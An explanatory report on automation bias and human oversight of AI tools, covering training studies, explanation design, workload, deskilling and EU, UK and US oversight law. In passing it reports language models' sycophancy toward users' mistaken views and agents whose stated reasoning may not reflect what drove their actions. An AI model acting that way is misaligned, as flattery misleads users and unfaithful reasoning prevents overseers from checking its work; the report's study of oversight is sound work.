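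Operators can also cause the errors they accept from a chatbot, because language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether people could learn to prevent it. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their importance for surviving an imagined emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final answer. They did this twice before training and twice after.

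All participants watched a video that introduced AI and explained sycophancy. One group then received five general tips on writing clear prompts. The other learned to keep their own assumptions out of the question, ask the model for criticism and demand evidence. After this training, the odds that the model would repeat a user's mistaken item at the same place in the ranking fell by about three-quarters, relative to the change in the group with general tips. But the model still included users' mistaken items somewhere in its advice, and users' final rankings were no more accurate.

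Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the experiment tested only what the extra techniques added. Even so, the result shows why a trainer should measure decisions as well as technique. Participants had learned to ask better questions, but this made no detectable difference to their answers. How much they knew at the start did make a difference. People whose first rankings were better got better advice from the model and gave better final answers.

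### Knowing the tool's weak points and knowing the subject

An operator who knows that a tool often misses small bleeds near the skull has a reason to look there without doubting everything else the tool reports. Such knowledge should raise H without raising F. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Cabrera and others in which people were told where an AI system tended to fail. They became better at detecting its errors and relied on it more appropriately in all three fields tested. Blanchard and colleagues call such targeted information promising but say the evidence remains limited.

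Before staff can be trained on the system's weak points, somebody has to find them by comparing its outputs with confirmed diagnoses at each site. The hospital would have to repeat both the comparison and the training after every substantial update.

An organisation can also put warnings about particular cases on the screen. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 doctors already trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

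Both groups had trained in AI, so the gain was in addition to any effect of that training. The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The ratings came from three other language models. If those models make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, a doctor will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and will have to reject the rating as well as the diagnosis.

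Operators who know the subject can judge an output against what they know. The clearest example is the advanced radiology residents who recognised bad risk estimates. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues calculate an odds ratio of 0.09 for the residents' level of training, a very strong protective effect, but they want larger studies to confirm it. The result did not come from a trial that randomly assigned residents to two or five years of practice, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

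A course can't give new staff five years of experience, but an organisation can have them learn to handle cases without the tool and pass a test before they use it, as the Berlin psychologists did. Even so, in the AutoCAMS experiment, a fifth of the students who had passed the test but had not seen the aid fail accepted a wrong diagnosis.

### Patriot crews in 2003

Training can also make operators worse at catching errors if it teaches them to trust the system. Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire on them largely automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, and on 2 April they hit an American F/A-18, killing the pilot.

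The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that they were fully trained, and that their training contributed to the accident. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats instead of those they were likely to meet in Iraq, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

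The crew's decision made sense given what they had learned. Telling them to be more suspicious of the system's classifications would have been dangerous, because rejecting a correct one when a missile is coming can kill everyone at the site. They needed better ways to tell a missile from an aircraft, such as checking the track's speed and course against the routes friendly aircraft were using. They also needed to know that friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles in that airspace, which made a false alarm far more likely than in a drill where every target is hostile.

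John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootings for the army and returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He criticised training that relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in judging situations for themselves. In his view, the army had treated automation as a reason to expect less of operators, when supervising an automated system in combat requires more expertise than following its instructions.

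Inadequate training was one of several causes. The inquiry also pointed to the system's broad criteria for classifying missiles, a probable fault in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly, and the battery's poor communications with other units. A better-trained crew with the same minute to decide and the same display might still have fired. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's meaningful control of an AI system. The crew in Kuwait could have refused to fire, but they had learned to accept the system's classification.

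### What a competence test would contain

*Task 5*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists what staff should learn before they use AI in decisions about people, including the basics of machine learning, the limits of statistical generalisation, and error measures that can conflict with each other. It also asks organisations to address both over-reliance and excessive distrust, and to teach staff to apply a result to the individual in front of them. The syllabus is sensible, but an organisation that tested it only with written questions would learn little about how staff behave, because even Skitka's students would have passed a question on whether the aid could be wrong.

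A better test would have operators work on cases. The evidence from the trials suggests four parts.

| Part | What the operator does | What the examiner records |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outputs | Explains a score, a flag and a missing flag, using local figures | Misreadings, and how sure the operator was |
| Judging cases | Decides past cases with known answers, some of them with wrong outputs | H and F, scored separately for false alarms and missed problems |
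| Recalling evidence | States what the key evidence showed once it has left the screen | Whether the operator took it in |
| Acting | Carries out the next step after accepting or rejecting an output | Whether the step is allowed, and whether it works |

For the first part, an examiner might ask a nurse how many of the next 100 patients the tool flags on her ward will have sepsis, and over what period. She should also know what it means if the tool produces no score.

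The second part is the kind of test on past cases described earlier. The cases should come from the organisation's own files, since the tool may fail differently elsewhere. The Berlin experiments give another reason to include both kinds of error, because people can learn to catch one and still miss the other. Someone who also gets cases wrong without the tool may need to learn more about the subject before learning about automation bias.

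A short test can't reliably distinguish an operator who catches 70 percent of errors in the long run from one who catches half. On a test with ten wrong outputs, the first operator will usually catch between 4 and 9. With 40 wrong outputs, she will usually catch between 22 and 34. In a small test, an operator may also reject no right outputs. Because z is undefined for a share of zero, examiners commonly add half a case to the rejected and accepted counts before they calculate d′.

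If a tool is wrong 5 percent of the time, a realistic test with 40 errors would need 800 cases. The examiner therefore has to include a much higher share of errors, and operators who notice this will be more alert than they are at work. Such a test shows whether operators can recognise errors, but it doesn't show whether they will look for them during routine work. The organisation can test this by occasionally planting a case with a known error in the normal queue, provided that it tells staff in advance about the practice and withdraws each planted case before anyone acts on it.

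The recall questions are included because of the students who opened every reading and took in nothing. They should come immediately after a decision and ask for something specific, such as the patient's last blood pressure or the claimant's employment dates. Asking about a few cases is enough, but they should be chosen at random, because operators who knew which cases to expect questions on would memorise the details of those and not learn how to check the rest.

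The last part tests the organisation as well as the operator. A caseworker who rejects an output should be able to show where she records the rejection, whom she calls and what happens to the person concerned in the meantime. If she can't enter her decision in the software, or her supervisor sends it back unread, the organisation should discover this during a test. In the Australian job-seeker system described earlier, this test would have shown that staff had no opportunity to use their new discretion.

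The pass mark should vary between jobs because it depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. An operator with an H of 70 percent and an F of 10 percent catches 35 of the 50 errors in the earlier example and wrongly rejects 95 correct outputs. Her review does more good than harm if a missed error is more than about 2.7 times as serious as a wrong rejection. The organisation should decide how serious the two mistakes are relative to each other before it sees anyone's results, with advice from people who understand the consequences for patients or claimants.

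The test can also show whether the course was worth giving. If an organisation can't train everyone at once, it can choose at random who goes first and test both groups before the second starts the course. This would supply the comparison with untrained staff that the trials in Pakistan lacked, at almost no extra cost. A second test some months later would show whether the effect had lasted. Staff should also retake the test when the software, the threshold or the mix of cases changes, since an earlier pass is weak evidence of how well they will do under the new conditions.

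Some operators will still miss errors after training, and the organisation should check which ones before it books another course. More practice will probably help if new staff miss errors that experienced colleagues catch. If experienced staff miss the same errors, the system may not be showing them the evidence they need, and the organisation will have to change what operators can see or stop relying on them to catch those errors.

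## Explanations, workload and loss of skill

An organisation can change what operators see on their screens by explaining each output, showing its level of certainty, or hiding it until the operator has made her own decision. None of these changes gives her more time or protects her from a manager who dislikes overrides.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation is useful if checking it is easier than working through the case from scratch. Suppose a benefits system flags a claim because an employer reported wages for March and the claimant did not. A caseworker can check one payslip and settle the matter. If the system instead listed the weights of 40 factors, checking them would take her longer than assessing the claim herself. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis in which explanations reduced over-reliance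 mainly when they made the task easier and people had a good reason to look for mistakes.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 208 people recruited online. Each participant saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could accept the verdict or say that it needed more research, and they could open the two documents the model had used. One group saw only the verdict and a certainty figure. A second group also read the model's reasons for its verdict, and a third read what had made the model more or less certain.

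| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 76.1 percent | 71.4 percent | 72.8 percent |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 39.5 percent | 32.1 percent | 35.5 percent |
| Participants who opened every document | 57 percent | 55 percent | 83 percent |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. d′, which measures how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones, is about 1.0 in all three groups when calculated from these averages. But people who had an explanation were less likely to read all the evidence.

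Some participants said they spotted errors in the model's logic by reading its explanation, which they could do because the evidence was on the same screen. An operator without the evidence, or without time to read it, has only the model's explanation, which is fluent even when the verdict is wrong. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, and suggest that easy access to the documents may have prevented this in their own study. In earlier research that put the evidence behind links, only 10 to 28 percent of people opened them.

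These participants had better conditions than most operators. They had up to five minutes for each claim and could ask for more research without penalty. Half the verdicts were wrong, which probably made the participants more suspicious than staff who use a generally reliable tool.

### Showing certainty or holding back the output

Participants in the same experiment accepted 63 percent of the verdicts with high certainty and 47 percent of those with low certainty, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that both kinds of verdict were wrong equally often. The certainty figure influenced participants even though it was no guide to whether a verdict was correct. They could not have known this, and relying on the figure would have been sensible if the system had been well calibrated. An organisation should therefore check calibration on its own cases before it shows staff a certainty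 figure.

The certainty figure was also easy to misread. The model labelled the windmill claim false with 31 percent certainty. The researchers had calculated certainty from how evenly the model divided probability between "true" and "false", but a reader could take 31 percent as the probability that the label was right, which would mean the claim was more likely true. A plain phrase may work better than a number, and Warren and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance.

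Cognitive forcing makes the operator record her own decision before she sees the output. A milder version only delays the output to give her time to think. Both should reduce anchoring, because she can't start from an answer she hasn't seen, but neither ensures that she will consider the output fairly afterwards. The child welfare teams in Douglas County, who discussed each report before looking at the score, seldom changed their minds. The medical students who ranked diagnoses before consulting a chatbot often changed theirs, sometimes for the worse. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the output first, so we don't know how much the order mattered.

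In another proposal, called evaluative AI, the system shows evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one. A doctor would see which findings on a scan suggest a bleed and which suggest an old injury, and would then have to weigh them herself.

Any design that makes the operator think through the whole case uses up the time the software was meant to save. An organisation could reserve cognitive forcing for its most serious decisions.

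### Fifty seconds for each output

An operator who has to review 500 outputs in a seven-hour day has about 50 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If she spent five minutes on each, she could review only 84.

Suppose also that 25 of the 500 outputs are wrong, and that a 50-second glance catches 20 percent of errors while a careful three-minute check catches 70 percent. She has time for 140 careful checks. If the organisation knows where its tool is most often wrong, she can choose 140 cases that contain 15 of the errors.

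| How she spends the day | Outputs checked | Wrong outputs among them | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at every output | 500 | 25 | 5 |
| Checks a random sample carefully | 140 | 7 | about 5 |
| Carefully checks cases where the tool is weak | 140 | 15 | 10 or 11 |

With these invented figures, glancing at every output catches no more errors than reading some and leaving 360 unread. Targeted checks catch twice as many, but the organisation must first find the tool's weak points. It must also admit that nobody reviews most outputs, which may be harder than claiming that a person has seen them all.

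In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) put psychologists and computer scientists under even greater time pressure. Participants had 20 minutes to check a language model's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer the model was likely to misjudge, or concentrating on borderline cases. Some preferred to check answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but this may leave the hardest cases unchecked.

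Time pressure can also limit how many outputs an operator rejects. Suppose accepting an output takes 20 seconds, but rejecting one takes ten minutes because she has to redo the case and write a justification. She can then reject at most 26 of the 500 outputs (26 × 600 + 474 × 20 = 25,080 seconds), or about 5 percent, even if the tool is wrong 20 percent of the time and she recognises every error. A manager who wants her to reject more wrong outputs would have to lower her target or make rejections quicker.

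Pressure for speed may also make people worse at noticing errors later. In his own research, Spatola found that people came to rely more on systems designed for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave direct answers instead of helping them think. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, the people who relied on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. His article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but it suggests that productivity could look excellent to a manager in the first few months while staff were becoming less vigilant. He recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after they have used a system for some time.

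### Advisers who disagreed without saying so

According to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, advisers in the Polish employment offices described earlier changed the computer's category for a job seeker in just under 1 in 100 cases. They rarely did so because they lacked time and feared their supervisors.

The low override rate did not mean staff trusted the system. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres said it was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent thought it should change. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that even critical staff were reluctant to override the algorithm. Some worked around it without openly correcting the result, so the official override rate understated how often they disagreed.

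Staff also had discretion over what went into the system. Advisers asked job seekers about their main obstacle to finding work and had to match each answer to one of 22 options. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), by the same two researchers, points out that staff had to make many such judgements without legal rules to guide them, although the ministry had introduced the system partly to standardise decisions.

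Job seekers had no right to know how the system reached its result, so they could seldom show an adviser where it went wrong. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, eventually obtained and published the questions and scoring rules. This helped people understand their category, but it also helped some manipulate the result.

In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that make people over-rely on automation. Using the Polish case, she identifies four types of factor that shape oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training mainly affects professionalism. The ministry's policy was to give advisers the final say but also to make decisions more uniform, and training could not have resolved that conflict.

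AlgorithmWatch found that many offices treated the computer's result as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment. Because the offices all had the same software and national rules, local management probably explains some of the difference. An organisation can therefore change how staff use a system without replacing it. It could count a well-reasoned rejection of the computer's result as completed work, and protect the person who made it if it proves wrong.

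### Bainbridge's irony

Even operators with enough time and authority may gradually lose the skill they need. This is the best-known argument in Bainbridge's 1983 paper, "Ironies of automation". As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it, the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so she is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

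Suppose a radiologist used to read 5,000 scans a year, and new software now handles all but the most difficult 2 percent. She reads 100 scans a year and no longer sees the ordinary ones from which she learned what normal looks like. If the software improves and leaves her only 1 percent, she reads 50. A more reliable system therefore gives her less practice for the cases it can't handle. Her successor, who starts after the software arrives, may never have read thousands of ordinary scans.

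The argument applies less directly to software that only advises. A doctor who still examines every scan gets plenty of practice if she looks at the whole image and not just the marked areas. Researchers have to measure whether her skill declines.

### What happened to detection in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some clinics use software that marks possible growths on the live video. In 20 randomised trials, such software raised the rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points.

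In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. After the introduction, the centres used AI on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had practised for an average of 27.6 years and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

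Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

This resembles Bainbridge's irony, except that the doctors kept practising, doing almost half of their examinations without the software after it arrived. If the software caused the fall, they may have got used to waiting for its marks and searched less actively, which is a change of habit more than a loss of skill. A reminder or regular feedback might correct a habit, but a doctor who had lost the skill would need to practise again.

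The software may have caused only part of the fall, or none of it. Sánchez notes that the study did not randomise the periods, so a general trend, the season or a change in the patients could have affected the result. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of patients had come for an examination. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

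Workload is another possible cause. The study includes 795 examinations from before the software arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, with and without the software. The later total is 74 percent higher for a period of similar length, even though it excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. Doctors with less time for each patient might have found fewer adenomas even if nobody had installed the software.

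It's also unclear how much the fall mattered for patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost the same in both periods, though these are rare and a study of this size could easily miss a change. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre objects that losing unaided skill may not matter if AI helps doctors find more cancers overall. The loss might be acceptable if the software were always available and never missed anything, but the breast screening readers at Nottingham did much worse on the cancers the software had missed when they used it than when they read without it.

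A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a different company's software. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
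|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Once the researchers had accounted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before they had used it. A moderate loss of skill is still possible, because the plausible range for the experienced doctors runs from 24 percent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 percent higher. The doctors also worked entirely without the software in the last phase, so any bad habits could have faded as they practised.

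Early training may even benefit from such software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had learned with it had better results in their later independent work. This is weak evidence, because they studied only six doctors and used existing records, but it is a reason not to assume that learning with software always harms skill.

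Researchers could look for a decline in Poland and Norway only because doctors there sometimes worked without the software. A hospital that never turns its software off can't tell whether staff are losing their unaided skill. Regular sessions without it would give staff practice and the hospital data on their skill, although patients examined in those sessions might lose the benefit of the software. For scans and other stored images, staff can practise on old cases without that risk.

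### AI agents and the volume of output

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out steps towards a goal with little human direction. A predictive system typically gives the operator one output for each case, while an agent may give her a plan, dozens of actions, the results of each action and a long account of its reasoning.

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to complete a task, and each step has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. An operator who spends 50 seconds checking each step would need about 33 minutes to review the task. She could read only the final result, but it might not show that the agent had changed the wrong file at step 12.

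*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to examine how people oversee agents. It describes a "goal-plan-execution gap", in which an agent can misunderstand what the user wants, make a poor plan for a goal it has understood, or carry out a good plan badly. A reviewer who approves the plan has therefore not checked what the agent will do.

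Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its later actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Many agents also ask the user for permission as they work, and people who receive many requests stop reading them closely, much as nurses do with false alerts. The agent's account of its reasoning does not solve the problem, because it may not reflect what led to an action.

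Careless approval could also affect future systems. Developers often train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could reinforce poor oversight. If users routinely approve work they haven't read, their approval may train a model to repeat its mistakes.

The paper recommends that developers build in pauses at important points and help users regain their understanding of what an agent is doing. It also recommends that organisations deploying agents train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them between tasks and preserve their skill in the underlying work. These are proposals, and much of the evidence for them concerns chatbots and older forms of automation. Passi co-wrote both works, so their agreement is not independent support.

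An organisation could also require approval only for actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as making a payment or deleting records. If 3 of the 40 steps were like this, an operator with ten minutes could spend more than three minutes on each. She would still miss errors in the other 37 steps, so the organisation would need backups and a way to reverse those steps.

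## What the law asks of the people who operate these systems

Laws on automated decisions usually rely on a person to check the output. They differ on whether that person must be able to interpret it, and on who must prove that the person can. Some laws require organisations to put a competent person in charge, while others only add obligations when no competent person takes part, so an organisation can comply without one.

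### The EU's duty to teach staff about AI

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers every organisation that develops or uses an AI system, whatever its size, and extends to contractors as well as employees. Under the Act, an organisation that uses a system is a "deployer", and "operator" means bodies such as developers, importers and deployers, so a caseworker who uses the system is not an operator.

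Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) reports that the original article required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The European Commission later proposed dropping this duty and assigning the task to itself and national governments. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU's legislators softened the duty instead. The new version is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026.

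Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the old and new wording together, shows that organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation and would burden smaller ones in particular.

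The change is smaller than it may look, because the old duty already required only best efforts. Still, an inspector who could once have asked whether a nurse knew enough to use her hospital's sepsis alerts can now ask only what the hospital did to help the nurse learn. The hospital's measures must still take account of what staff already know and where they use the system, so a general video about chatbots might not be enough.

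Even a diligent organisation could satisfy Article 4 without teaching anyone to interpret a score. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms, but the definition does not mention interpreting an output. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, suggests starting with the basics and history of AI, then covering the organisation's legal role and the technology it uses, and finally training people for their own jobs. A nurse would probably not learn how many of her alerts were false until that last stage.

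### What overseers of high-risk systems must be able to do

The AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, policing or medical devices. Article 14(4) requires the developer to supply such a system in a way that allows the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples use the head-scan tool described at the beginning.

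| What overseers must be enabled to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions | A doctor knows that the tool often misses small bleeds, and notices that flags have become rarer since the hospital replaced its scanner |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept the tool's flags |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a score of 0.8 means |
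| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can send a flagged patient home |
| Intervene or stop the system | She can have the tool switched off |

EU law explicitly says that the operator should be able to interpret the output, but Article 14 concerns what the developer makes possible. A developer could supply a clear screen and a good manual to a hospital whose staff never read the manual. Article 26(2) therefore requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Because the article lists competence and training separately, an organisation would be unwise to assume that completing a course proves both.

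The requirement on automation bias is weak because people only have to remain aware of the tendency, and the students in Skitka's flight simulator often followed their automated aid even though they knew it could be wrong.

Developers may also be unable to explain their own products. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of recruitment software. Many such products rely on a language model from another company. The software extracts information from a CV and a job description, converts each into a list of numbers, and scores the candidate by how similar the lists are. A common measure is cosine similarity:

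similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. A score of 0.8 means the lists point in similar directions, but a recruiter could easily misread it as an 80 percent chance that the candidate will do the job well. If the company that built the language model won't disclose how it works, the developer of the recruitment software may not be able to say why one CV scored higher than another. Punzi and colleagues warn that the employer may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully.

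None of these high-risk duties applies yet. For uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, they begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) points out that Article 26(2) still requires more than the softened Article 4, but the Omnibus postponed Article 26 too.

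Some systems may remain exempt even then. The Act covers a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if they don't change, but a private employer could keep using an unchanged ranking tool for years without having to show that anyone competent oversees it.

The main EU rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The decision still falls under Article 22 if a bank clerk follows the score without much thought.

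Training can help an organisation show that a decision was not solely automated. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes an Austrian ruling in which the court took into account advisers' training in assessing people independently. The court also considered routine checks of the results, records, discussions with the people affected and a right to independent review, so the training might not have been enough by itself.

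### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that somebody must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who misunderstands a score can hardly be competent to change a decision based on it, although the test does not mention interpretation.

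In 2026 the ICO reported on employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most believed the tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who advanced. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. Managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates with scores near the bottom.

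The ICO gives the example of a manager trained to review every score. The tool labels candidates red, amber or green. She concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of the red candidates solely automated, even though she clicked the button and her employer had trained her properly.

So one recruitment round can contain both kinds of decision. Suppose 600 people apply, and the tool labels 60 green, 140 amber and 400 red. The manager spends five minutes on each green candidate and on half of the ambers, which takes her almost 11 hours. She has properly considered 130 people, and the software has in effect rejected the other 470. Giving each of them five minutes would take another 39 hours. An auditor who looked only at the files of the people she hired would find that she had reviewed each one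 carefully.

The ICO does not say how many employers or candidates its finding covers, so the finding can't show how common the problem is across the economy. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent of 1,000 recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely. Those employers may know that their rejections are automated, whereas the employers in the ICO's finding thought that a person was deciding.

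An employer in this position can either have someone properly consider every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards. These include letting candidates give their views, contest the decision and have a person review it. A reform of British law has made the second option easier. Shoosmiths explains that organisations used to need consent, a contract or specific legal authority for solely automated decisions with significant effects, which gave them a reason to involve a person. Those restrictions now apply only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

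The easier option could be better for some candidates, because an employer that admits its software rejects people has to give them a way to object, whereas one that wrongly claims human involvement may offer them nothing. But a later review helps only those who know they can ask for one, and a rejected candidate may have little reason to suspect that the score was wrong.

### California and the US federal government

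Under rules from California's privacy regulator, approved in September 2025, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the system's output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. If nobody meets all three conditions, the technology has in effect replaced human decision-making.

The business must then tell people about the technology before using it on them, explain on request how it works, and in many cases let them opt out. The rules cover important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

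This wording is the clearest in any of these laws, but it doesn't require lenders to train anyone. A lender can leave its staff untrained if it gives customers the notices and choices that the rules require. To avoid those obligations, it must be able to say that its staff understand the scores. The definition doesn't specify how well staff must understand the scores or how to test their understanding.

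Federal agencies must train the people who operate "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires enough training and assessment for operators to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. Agencies had a year to put this and other safeguards in place, and are supposed to stop using any system that does not comply unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum does not give people harmed by a misread score a right to sue.

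### Who has to prove it

| Rule | Does it require someone who can interpret the output? | What the organisation has to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | No | That it took suitable measures to teach staff about AI |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2), from December 2027 | Yes, for high-risk systems | That the overseers are competent and have training, authority and support |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Only if it wants the decision to count as human | That someone competent properly considered each case |
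| California's rules | Only if it wants the decision to count as human | That someone knew how to interpret the output, reviewed it and could change the decision |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact systems in federal agencies | That training and assessment were sufficient |

Under both versions of the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies. The ICO criticised employers partly because they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores. In practice, an organisation may never have to demonstrate compliance unless a regulator asks or somebody complains.

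People seeking compensation have a harder time. Bauer notes that in February 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have adjusted court procedures to deal with evidence about AI. That leaves a revised law on defective products, which EU countries had to adopt by 9 December 2026. It requires companies to disclose evidence and sometimes lets courts presume that a product was defective. This may help a patient harmed by faulty software, but it is less useful if the software worked as designed and an untrained doctor misread it. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests another route, because an organisation whose staff lack AI literacy may have breached its duty of care, especially if someone comes to harm.

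### Green's objection

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies require. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

He finds little support for any of the three approaches. An organisation can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving people discretion does not ensure they use it well. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often departed from risk scores, typically by detaining more people.

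Rules that call for meaningful human input usually require that the person has the power to override the algorithm, understands it and considers other information. Green objects that many officials already have that power, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice, and that people still rely too much on automation even after training. He also questions the idea that a good reviewer must often disagree with the system. He argues that if officials distrust a tool so much that they expect staff to keep overriding it, they should improve it or stop using it.

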